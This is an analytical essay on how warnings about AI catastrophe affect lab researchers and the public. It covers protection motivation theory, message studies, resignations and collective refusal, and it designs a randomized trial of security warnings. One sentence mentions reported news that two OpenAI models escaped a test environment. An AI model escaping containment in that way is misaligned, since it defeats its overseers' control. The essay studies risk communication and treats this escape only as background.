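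Two of Coxon's Anthropic colleagues largely supported him. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, said Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He wrote that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing against less responsible companies.

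Witte's model predicts denial or avoidance from people who see a serious threat and no remedy. Hubinger described the danger in public and works on it every day, so he did neither. His case is weak evidence against the model, because people who avoid the subject don't post about it, and public replies therefore can't show how common avoidance is. Hubinger may also believe in a different remedy, such as better safety research, even though he thinks the labs are not clearly on track.

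The public record fits at least four explanations of why people who accept the threat keep working at a lab. They could all be partly true, even of the same person.

| Explanation | Public statement that fits it | A question that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping seems useless because a rival would continue | Marks says developers fear less responsible rivals | Would you stop if every rival did? |
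| Staying seems the best way to reduce the danger | Marks hopes his safety research will lower the risk | Would you stay if your job had nothing to do with safety? |
| The rewards are too good to give up | Marks mentions commercial incentives | Would you stay if you could sell all your shares today? |
| Exaggerating rivals' recklessness makes it easier to carry on | Coxon described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China | What evidence would convince you that a rival is careful? |

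Only the first explanation is a simple case of low response efficacy, and only the last is clearly a defensive response. A message that offered a credible agreement between labs would help with the first, but might have little effect on someone who stays for the money.

### Did early warnings help to start the race?

Some critics think that warnings about advanced AI have already backfired on a large scale. They say some people accepted the warnings, concluded that someone would soon build very powerful AI, and founded or joined labs so that careful people would build it first. Gregory gives an example from 2017 in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk, then a funder of OpenAI, that the world was not ready for what was coming. In the same email, he set out a path to dominance that included the instruction to "lock down an overwhelming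 hardware advantage". Less than a week later, Musk urged American governors to regulate AI.

Anthropic is the critics' other main example. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021, and the company has long presented itself as the more responsible lab, as Huamani (2026) notes in *'Gambling with our lives'*. Before 2021, Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he wanted OpenAI to scale up its language model as fast as possible but delay its release, in the hope that a lead would give careful people time to make the technology safe.

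The labs argue mainly that if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world is better off with a cautious developer in front than a reckless one, and that researchers may need the most capable models to learn how to control them. Marks describes the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", as making AIs good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's systems.

Critics answer that acting on the first argument helped make it true. According to Hao, Google's leaders and Chinese companies invested far less than OpenAI in large language models until ChatGPT showed that people wanted them. Training on human feedback, which some of the same researchers developed as safety work, also made the models more useful as products. Some critics guess that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

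Defenders can reply that Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design these models depend on, so another company might have scaled it up soon afterwards, perhaps with fewer employees who worried about catastrophe. Nobody can test this. It is also unclear how much the warnings contributed, since the founders had other reasons to build AI, including money, curiosity and ambition. They may be sincere in giving safety as their reason and still have done much the same without the warnings.

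Whether the warnings backfired depends on what would have happened without them, which is unknown. They backfired if the industry would have been slower and more cautious, but they helped if the same race would have happened with less safety research, even though many of the people who gave the warnings dislike the result.

Protection motivation theory can readily explain why someone would build the technology they fear. In the theory's additive form, a more frightening warning raises a person's motivation for every response equally, so their ranking of the responses doesn't change. Someone who thinks a careful lab would do more good than a campaign for regulation will still prefer the lab, and the warning will make them more eager to start it.

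The theory can therefore predict how strongly a warning motivates people, but it can predict what they will do only if someone has first measured what they think of each option. After Coxon resigned, Amodei said he agreed with him much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), paddo concludes from this that the two never disagreed about the facts. They may well agree about the danger, but whether rivals would stop if Anthropic did is also a factual question, and it matters a great deal to the choice between resigning and continuing to build.

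A warning can still change how researchers rank their options by changing their beliefs about efficacy. The sentence "Someone will build this within five years, whatever we do" makes restraint look futile and building it first look more useful. A lab that wants its researchers to slow down should leave out such a claim unless it has good evidence for it.

### Message studies with the public

Three studies have tested how people outside the labs respond to messages about AI risk. The most informative randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. One article covered only the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

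The fear article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the highest rating to the risk of an AI catastrophe that wipes out humanity, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause on some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they had more faith in regulation and found the article more credible, but the differences between the three articles could have been due to chance.

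These results are evidence against a general backfire effect, because people who read an article with no remedy were more willing to support regulation than people who read no article. However, the agency and the pause were already in the survey questions, so readers of the fear article did not have to think of a remedy. The study also used only one article for each emotion, so other features of the writing could explain the differences. And a member of the public gives up nothing by supporting a pause, whereas a lab researcher who supports one may have to stop work they enjoy.

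The second study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed people at a Harvard University talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and the researchers matched responses from 89 who answered surveys both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly severe, if its developers face little interference, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

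Knowledge seemed to make people harder to move. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimates, compared with 22% of the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts went up and two went down. But if experts were just as likely to go up as the people who had heard a great deal, the chance that none of the ten would do so is

(1 − 0.22)¹⁰ ≈ 0.08

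so the result is weak evidence that experts are any different. There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. These people had also chosen to attend, and began with far higher estimates than most AI researchers give. Lab staff probably know as much as the better-informed half of the audience, so they may be hard to move too, as Field's small reading test hinted. Since the survey didn't ask what anyone could do about the risk, it can't show whether a more worried person feels more or less able to act.

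The third study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), was conducted for the Seismic Foundation and tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

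This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. The study recorded preferences, not actions such as signing a petition or contacting a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score partly to people's reluctance to think about death, but the respondents may instead have thought extinction unlikely. The first explanation involves a defensive response and the second a low perceived threat, and the rankings can't distinguish between them.

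Trippenbach and colleagues also caution that people in the AI safety community are unusually willing to engage with warnings of mortal danger. Many of the lab staff who signed the July statement probably are too. A warning about jobs might suit the public better, but it would give a researcher little reason to run another safety test.

### Four things to ask of a researcher

After Coxon's thread spread, a writer in Fortune (2026) asked, "So what do we do about it?" Coxon had urged lab researchers to "call for different conditions", which could mean many things. A sender could instead ask for a specific action, such as resigning, refusing a task, signing a joint statement or supporting binding rules. The ratings below are rough judgements, because nobody has measured how lab staff see these options.

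| Request | Response efficacy | Self-efficacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resign publicly | Low if the lab can easily replace the person, but occasionally high through publicity | High | Income, unvested shares and influence inside the lab |
| Refuse a task | Low alone, higher if few others can do the task or they refuse too | Moderate | Risk to the job and to standing with colleagues |
| Sign a joint statement | Tiny for one more signature, larger for the whole group | High | Usually low, especially if leaders have signed |
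| Support binding rules | Potentially the highest, since the rules would cover rivals | Low for passing a law, moderate for advising lawmakers | Time, and conflict if the employer opposes the rules |

If someone resigns and joins another lab, the race loses less labour than it seems to. Jan Leike left OpenAI over safety in 2024 and signed the July 2026 statement as an Anthropic employee. But Coxon said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up those shares made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, which matters to an audience suspicious of companies that advertise the dangers of their own products.

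A public resignation may achieve more through the attention it attracts, but few people can count on that. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Leike's similar post in 2024 had 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon benefited from growing public anger about data centres, and perhaps from a cascade in which people took a claim more seriously because they kept seeing it. Neither has much to do with the quality of the argument, so another researcher who resigns publicly may well get an audience closer to the size of Sharma's.

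Refusing a task gives a researcher more direct influence, at least for a while. Coxon asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". If five people can start the run, one refusal may delay it by an hour, but five could stop it until the lab finds someone else. A request to refuse is easier to follow if it names a condition, such as completing a missing safety test, because the researcher can then offer to start the run once the condition is met.

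Joint statements take little effort, and politicians do notice them. A week after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, US congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and called for mandatory rules, according to his office's *STATEMENT* (2026). In September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up an agreed framework for pacing their work, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). But the security incidents had alarmed politicians too, and Gottheimer mentioned them first, so the joint statement may not deserve most of the credit. Later signatories may also have copied earlier ones, in which case the 1,200 names represent fewer independent judgements.

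Binding rules could get labs to slow where a statement can't, because they change what a lab gains by continuing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 points on any lab that continues. Continuing is then worth 4 − 2 = 2 if the rival slows and 1 − 2 = −1 if it doesn't, while slowing is still worth 3 and 0. The lab now does better by slowing whatever its rival does, so it doesn't have to trust its rival, though it does have to trust that regulators can detect a violation and that the law reaches every serious competitor.

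Joint action is a lot for one employee to hope for. In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause, saying China would not pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes the New York lawmaker Alex Bores, who accused technology companies of asking for restraint while their lobbyists fight it. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. A researcher can still explain to legislators which tests are feasible and ask their employer to publish its lobbying positions. If the lab's leaders want staff to believe that joint action is possible, supporting a law that requires such audits would be more persuasive than another warning.

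Staff can also make refusing less lonely by making each person's refusal conditional on the others'. Suppose eight people can each start a training run. Each could sign a promise not to start it without a particular safety test and give the promise to a trusted colleague. The promises would take effect only once all eight had signed, so nobody would risk their job alone, and every signature would matter equally. If one person declined, the other seven would lose nothing and would learn that refusing on their own would not have stopped the run.

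## Testing a message and detecting backfire

When Dupuis and Renaud asked security chiefs about fear appeals, one wrote of their effect, "We never specifically measured it." A lab can measure the effect by sending different versions of a warning to randomly chosen staff and comparing their behaviour with that of colleagues who receive no warning.

Suppose a lab wants its engineers to disconnect third-party apps they no longer use from their work accounts, because an intruder could get in through one. The lab's systems record who does this, so a trial could produce a result within weeks. A warning about catastrophe is much harder to test, because the lab would first have to narrow its request to something it can count, such as reporting a worrying test result within a day.

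### Four messages and a group that gets none

The trial would combine a low or high threat with the presence or absence of efficacy content.

| | Without efficacy content | With efficacy content |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat | "Old apps may still have access to your account. Please disconnect any you don't use by Friday." | The same, plus: "A disconnected app loses access at once. The settings page lists your apps, and we can help at your desk on Tuesday." |
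| High threat | "An intruder who breaks into an old app could read your team's code and write to colleagues as you. Please disconnect any you don't use by Friday." | The same, plus the sentences about access, the settings page and help |

A fifth group gets no message but can use the settings page as before. The lab should pad the shorter messages with neutral sentences, so that length doesn't explain any difference.

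Balla and Hagger recommend this kind of design, called factorial, because it separates the effect of each ingredient from the effect of combining them. Wurtele and Maddux's exercise study used 16 combinations to vary severity, vulnerability, response efficacy and self-efficacy. Varying all six components of the theory would require 64, far too many for a lab. Even simple factorial designs were rare when Peters and colleagues reviewed the research.

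The lab needs the fifth group, which gets no message, to detect backfire. Suppose 15% of engineers who get the low-threat message disconnect an app, compared with 12% of those who get the high-threat message. If 8% of the no-message group disconnect one, both messages helped, but the high-threat message helped less. If 18% disconnect one, both messages did harm. The lab couldn't distinguish these cases by comparing only the four groups that got messages.

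The lab can't detect every kind of harm by comparing against the no-message group, though. If hardly any engineers disconnect apps unprompted, the completion rate can barely fall, and even a message that infuriates people will appear to work. The lab therefore has to measure other outcomes too.

### What to count

Each outcome in the table has some level without any message, so the lab can compare all five groups.

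| Outcome | Sign of backfire, compared with no message | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Completed actions | Fewer engineers disconnect unused apps | Few would have done it unprompted |
| Workarounds | More engineers move work files to a personal account | Some may have lost an app they needed |
| Unapproved tools | More use of software the lab hasn't approved | A new product may have become popular that month |
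| Opt-outs | More people unsubscribe from the regular security newsletter or ask for exemptions | Some exemptions are reasonable |
| Near-miss reports | People report a smaller share of the problems they see | The number of problems may have changed |
| Departures | More people resign or leave sensitive projects | Few people leave in any month, and for many reasons |

A defensive response is most likely to show up as opt-outs or unreported problems, and reactance as workarounds and unapproved tools. Developers who leave may be showing either response, or they may have believed the warning and made a reasoned decision to go.

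With six outcomes and four messages to compare with silence, the lab would make 24 comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

The lab should choose one main outcome in advance and treat the others as warning signs to investigate. Departures are too rare to be the main outcome, because the trial would need about 1,140 people in each group to detect a doubling from 2% to 4% over three months. Exit interviews would be more useful than a comparison of departure rates.

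### Fewer problems or fewer reports

A fall in near-miss reports could mean that the warning made people more careful or more reluctant to report. A lab normally sees only the number of reports, which is the number of near misses multiplied by the share that people report.

The security team can estimate the share by creating some problems itself. Suppose a group that got no message sends in 30 real reports in a month, and an equally large group that got a warning sends in 18. The team also sends each group 100 harmless fake phishing emails. If both groups report 30 of the fakes, the reporting rate is 30% in each, and the estimated numbers of real problems are

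30 / 0.3 = 100 without the warning

18 / 0.3 = 60 with it

so the warning probably prevented problems. If the warned group reports only 18 of the fakes, its estimate is 18 / 0.18 = 100, and the warning has only made people quieter.

Xiaowei Chen's dissertation used planted phishing emails in this way to evaluate two kinds of employee training. Employees who took either kind reported more of the planted emails than an untrained comparison group did.

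Fake emails are a poor test of whether people report their own mistakes, because nobody gets into trouble for reporting a stranger's email. The lab can instead take problems that its systems detect independently, such as a login from an unexpected country, and check how many account owners had already told someone. It can also ask all five groups, anonymously, whether they saw a problem last month and didn't report it. If reports of other people's mistakes stay steady while reports of people's own mistakes disappear, fear of blame is the most likely reason.

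### Measuring beliefs without giving the trial away

Behaviour shows whether a message did harm, but not why. Renaud and Dupuis set out a protocol for fear-appeal experiments that measures people at four points:

1. Before the message: fear and general emotional state, knowledge of the threat, current behaviour and support from other people.
2. Just after it: fear and other emotions, the beliefs in protection motivation theory, whether the action is feasible, and both protective and defensive responses.
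3. After people act: whether the action relieved their fear.
4. After a delay: whether they have kept it up.

They suggest starting with a delay of a week. For old apps, a lab should check again after about three months, when engineers have had time to connect new ones. Fear may also change from week to week. Temple University's *How fear shapes cybersecurity in the age of AI* (2026) announces a forthcoming study by D'Arcy, Cram and Benlian on how employees' control of their fear fluctuates.

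The full protocol would take too long for busy engineers, but ten statements, each rated from 1 to 7, would cover the essentials. None of them mentions the message, so the no-message group can rate them too.

| Measure | Statements |
|---|---|
| Fear | "The thought of an intruder in my work account makes me nervous." "It frightens me." |
| Response efficacy | "Disconnecting old apps would make my account safer." "It would close a route that intruders really use." |
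| Self-efficacy | "I could disconnect my old apps today." "I know which ones are safe to remove." |
| Defensive response | "I try not to think about attacks on my account." "There is no point in worrying about them." |
| Reactance | "The security team tries to make decisions that should be mine." "Its requests make me angry." |

Each measure has two statements because a single question can produce a false appearance of backfire. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes an attempt to repeat a 2017 study in which Pluviano and colleagues reported backfire. The new study used several questions per belief, measured people beforehand, immediately afterwards and a week later, and found no backfire. Two questions may still be too few. In *When information security depends on font size*, the researchers dropped their severity measure because people's answers to its questions were too inconsistent.

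Early measurement can also miss harm. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports experiments on whether correcting a false claim can spread it. The researchers expected harm only after a week, once people had forgotten the correction but still found the claim familiar. An engineer's resentment of a safety message might likewise grow after a third reminder.

Comparing answers before and after a message can mislead even when the questions are good. Yu and Chen (2015) explain in *The need to control for regression to the mean* that people with an extreme score on one occasion tend to score closer to the average on the next. If answers on two occasions have a correlation of 0.6, engineers whose intention starts 1.5 standard deviations above average would be expected to score only 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 standard deviations above it the next time, even without a message. A security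 team could mistake this drop for backfire among its keenest engineers, but equally keen engineers in the no-message group would show the same drop. Chen's trial also needed a comparison group, because both kinds of training seemed to make employees more willing to seek support, but only the role-playing group did better than the untrained group.

Asking people about fear may make them more alert, so Shuraida didn't measure it in the phishing trial. A lab could question a random half of the teams in each group and compare how the two halves behave. If the questions made no difference to behaviour, it can combine the halves. It should also record how many people in each group skip the questionnaire, since people who avoid the subject may be the most likely to skip it.

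### How many people the trial needs

Shuraida's two versions led 22% and 32.6% of staff to complete the training. Suppose a lab wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With these rates,

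n = 7.84 × (0.1716 + 0.2197) / 0.106² ≈ 273

A slightly more cautious formula gives 277, so 280 is a sensible target. As a check, the standard error of the difference with 280 people per group is

√(0.3913 / 280) ≈ 0.037

and 0.106 is about 2.8 times that, as the test requires.

This assumes that each engineer decides independently. If the lab assigns whole teams to a message, teammates will behave somewhat alike, and each extra teammate adds less information. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the number grows by a factor of

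1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

which gives 280 × 1.45 = 406 people, or about 41 teams, in each group. Five groups would need about 2,030 people.

That is enough to compare any one message with silence, but not to test whether efficacy changes the effect of threat. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2023) explains why. If the lab splits N people into two groups and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 2σ/√N. An interaction is a difference between two such differences, each based on half as many people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N. The lab therefore needs four times as many people in total to detect an interaction as large as the original effect.

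| Test | Total people | With teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| One message against another, or against silence | 560 | 812 |
| Interaction of 10.6 points, four messages | 2,240 | 3,248 |
| The same, plus a no-message group of equal size | 2,800 | 4,060 |

An interaction of 10.6 points would mean, for example, that threat raises completion by 10.6 points with efficacy content and has no effect without it. If efficacy content instead strengthened a threat that already worked, the interaction might be half as large, and the test would need 16 × 560 = 8,960 people in total, before allowing for teams. A lab that tested 560 people would have about a 10% chance of detecting that smaller interaction, and any statistically significant estimate would, on average, be more than three times the true size.

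Strong backfire would be easier to detect. If threat lowered completion by 10.6 points without efficacy content and raised it by 10.6 points with it, the interaction would be 21.2 points, and 560 people across the four messages would be enough to detect it. To confirm that the threat message without efficacy content was worse than sending no message, the lab would still need about 280 people in each group, before allowing for clustering within teams.

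These totals may be too low, because the difference Shuraida found could easily have overstated the true effect. If the longer message raised completion only from 22% to 27%, each group would need nearly 1,160 people. The effect may also depend on the audience. University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) summarises the finding by Tannenbaum and colleagues that fear appeals work better when more of the audience are women. Women made up about 64% of Shuraida's two groups, probably a much larger share than among engineers at a lab.

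### Why labs are hard to study

There may be very few people who matter most. If only 40 engineers can read the production weights and the lab splits them into two groups, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points between them.

Colleagues also forward messages to each other. If a fifth of the no-message group reads a copy and reacts as its recipients do, a true effect of 10.6 points shrinks to 8.5, and the lab needs about 1.56 times as many people to detect it. Assigning whole teams reduces this sharing but, in the example above, multiplies the required numbers by 1.45. The two costs are equal when the leaked share s satisfies

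1 / (1 − s)² = 1.45

or s ≈ 0.17. If a lab expects messages to reach more than about a sixth of the no-message group, and thinks that team assignment would stop most of this, it should assign teams.

Real incidents can interrupt a trial, as when a phishing attack hit the university during Shuraida's trial. If a lab had tested a warning about loss of control in July 2026, the test would have coincided with news that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment. Such news reaches every group, so it won't make a useless message look effective, but it may reduce how much the message adds.

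AI engineers run experiments themselves, so they may quickly notice that another team got a different email and guess that they are in a trial. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* lists participants' guesses about a study's aim among the possible causes of apparent backfire. An engineer who thinks the security team is testing obedience may get angry and disobey to make a point, which would look like backfire from the warning even though the trial caused it. Records of ordinary behaviour are less vulnerable to this problem than questionnaires. The lab can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was testing.

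A staggered rollout makes better use of a small staff. Suppose a lab has 60 teams and sends the warning to 20 randomly chosen teams every two weeks. Teams still waiting serve as the no-message group, and everyone gets the warning within four weeks. The lab should compare warned and waiting teams in the same week, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of an incident for an effect of the message. Once the last teams get the warning, no unwarned teams remain for a three-month comparison, so the lab may want to delay that wave if the threat isn't urgent.

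Labs could also pool their results. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations for a year, about 65 per organisation on average. Five labs that each enrolled 812 people would reach the 4,060 in the table. Each lab would have to assign its own teams at random and send the same messages as the others, and the analysts would combine the differences found within labs. Comparing one lab's warned staff with another's unwarned staff would confuse the message's effect with the effects of other differences between the companies. The labs would need to share only totals, not records of individual employees.

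### Conditions for experimenting on employees

The message that frightens people without telling them how to cope is the trial's most informative and its most ethically questionable. In Dupuis and Renaud's study of the ethics of fear appeals, researchers, security chiefs and members of the public all worried about frightening people who can't act. One of the study's six principles is to provide a feasible action, so all four messages above include the same request and a working link. The lab may leave out reassurance, but it shouldn't tell anyone that the remedy is useless, or make the action harder just to see what happens.

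This protects staff but weakens the test, because engineers who know how to disconnect an app will have high efficacy whatever the message leaves out. To learn about people who doubt the remedy, the lab would have to look at those whose earlier answers showed doubt. They may differ from their colleagues in other ways, but random assignment still allows a fair comparison between doubters who got the warning and those who got nothing.

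Another principle is to avoid deception without strong justification. A lab testing a message has little reason to deceive anyone, since it can vary how much it tells people about a real danger. One researcher, who had exaggerated a consequence in an earlier study, told Dupuis and Renaud that the resulting anger and resentment were reason enough not to do it again. Renaud and Dupuis add that the sender should first consider whether the threat justifies a fear appeal.

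Consent is harder, because asking for it before each trial would reveal the trial, and people who volunteer for fear experiments may react differently from those who don't. Of the 400 people Dupuis and Renaud surveyed, 44% approved of using fear in security messages, 47.5% disapproved, and the rest said it depended. Shuraida's ethics committee waived consent because the risk was small and the fake phishing was routine, and gave the researcher only anonymised data. A lab could tell all staff once a year that it tests its security messages, let anyone exclude their data, and have an outside ethics board approve each trial. The first two principles, independent approval and a clear benefit to participants, would be easier to meet if staff helped choose which messages to test.

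The trial could also expose employees, unlike paid volunteers, to punishment by their managers, because it records workarounds and unreported mistakes. An outside analyst should therefore hold the names and give the lab only group totals, leaving out groups so small that their totals could identify someone.

Dupuis and Renaud also advise senders to monitor a fear appeal while it runs and to be ready to stop it. The lab could agree in advance to stop if a warned group's reporting rate for fake emails falls clearly below that of the no-message group. Checking five times at the 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%, which is acceptable if a false alarm only means abandoning the trial. Afterwards, the lab should explain the trial to everyone and send the no-message group whichever version worked best. Dupuis and Renaud found such an explanation reported in only one of the 17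 security studies they reviewed.

### Results for and against the theory

The trial tests the theory only if the messages change the beliefs they target. If the high-threat message doesn't make anyone feel more vulnerable, a lack of effect on behaviour shows only that the message was weak.

| Result | Bearing on protection motivation theory |
|---|---|
| Threat raises completion about equally with and without efficacy content | Supports the additive form |
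| Threat raises completion only with efficacy content | Supports an interaction between threat and efficacy, without backfire |
| Threat without efficacy content lowers completion below the no-message group, mainly among people who doubt the remedy and avoid the subject | Counts against the additive form and supports a defensive path |
| People see more danger and trust the remedy more, but completion stays the same | Counts against the theory, if the margin of error is small |
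| Completion rises but none of the beliefs change | Doesn't support the theory; the message may have worked as a reminder |
| All four messages increase anger and workarounds, even among people who trust the remedy | Suggests reactance, which the theory leaves out |

Researchers often misread results that bear on the first two rows. Suppose threat raises completion by 10 points with efficacy content and by 4 points without it, each with a margin of error of 7. Only the 10-point effect is statistically significant, so it is tempting to conclude that threat needs efficacy. But the difference between the effects is 6 points, with a margin of

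√(7² + 7²) ≈ 10

so the two effects could easily be equal. The statistics blog Data Colada suspects that this mistake is one reason so many small studies seem to find interactions.

Balla and Hagger describe Hodgkins and Orbell's study of breast self-examination, in which the beliefs in protection motivation theory no longer predicted motivation once the researchers accounted for past behaviour. If the same happened at a lab, records of who had ignored earlier requests would be a better guide to who needs help than a survey of beliefs.

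The theory could also be too flexible to refute, because with a defensive path included it can explain a warning that helps, does nothing or does harm. Before the trial, the lab should therefore use engineers' earlier answers to record which of them it expects the high-threat message to harm. The theory predicts harm among those who already take the threat seriously but doubt the remedy. If completion instead falls mainly among engineers who trust the remedy and know how to use it, the message will have backfired, but not in the group the theory predicted.
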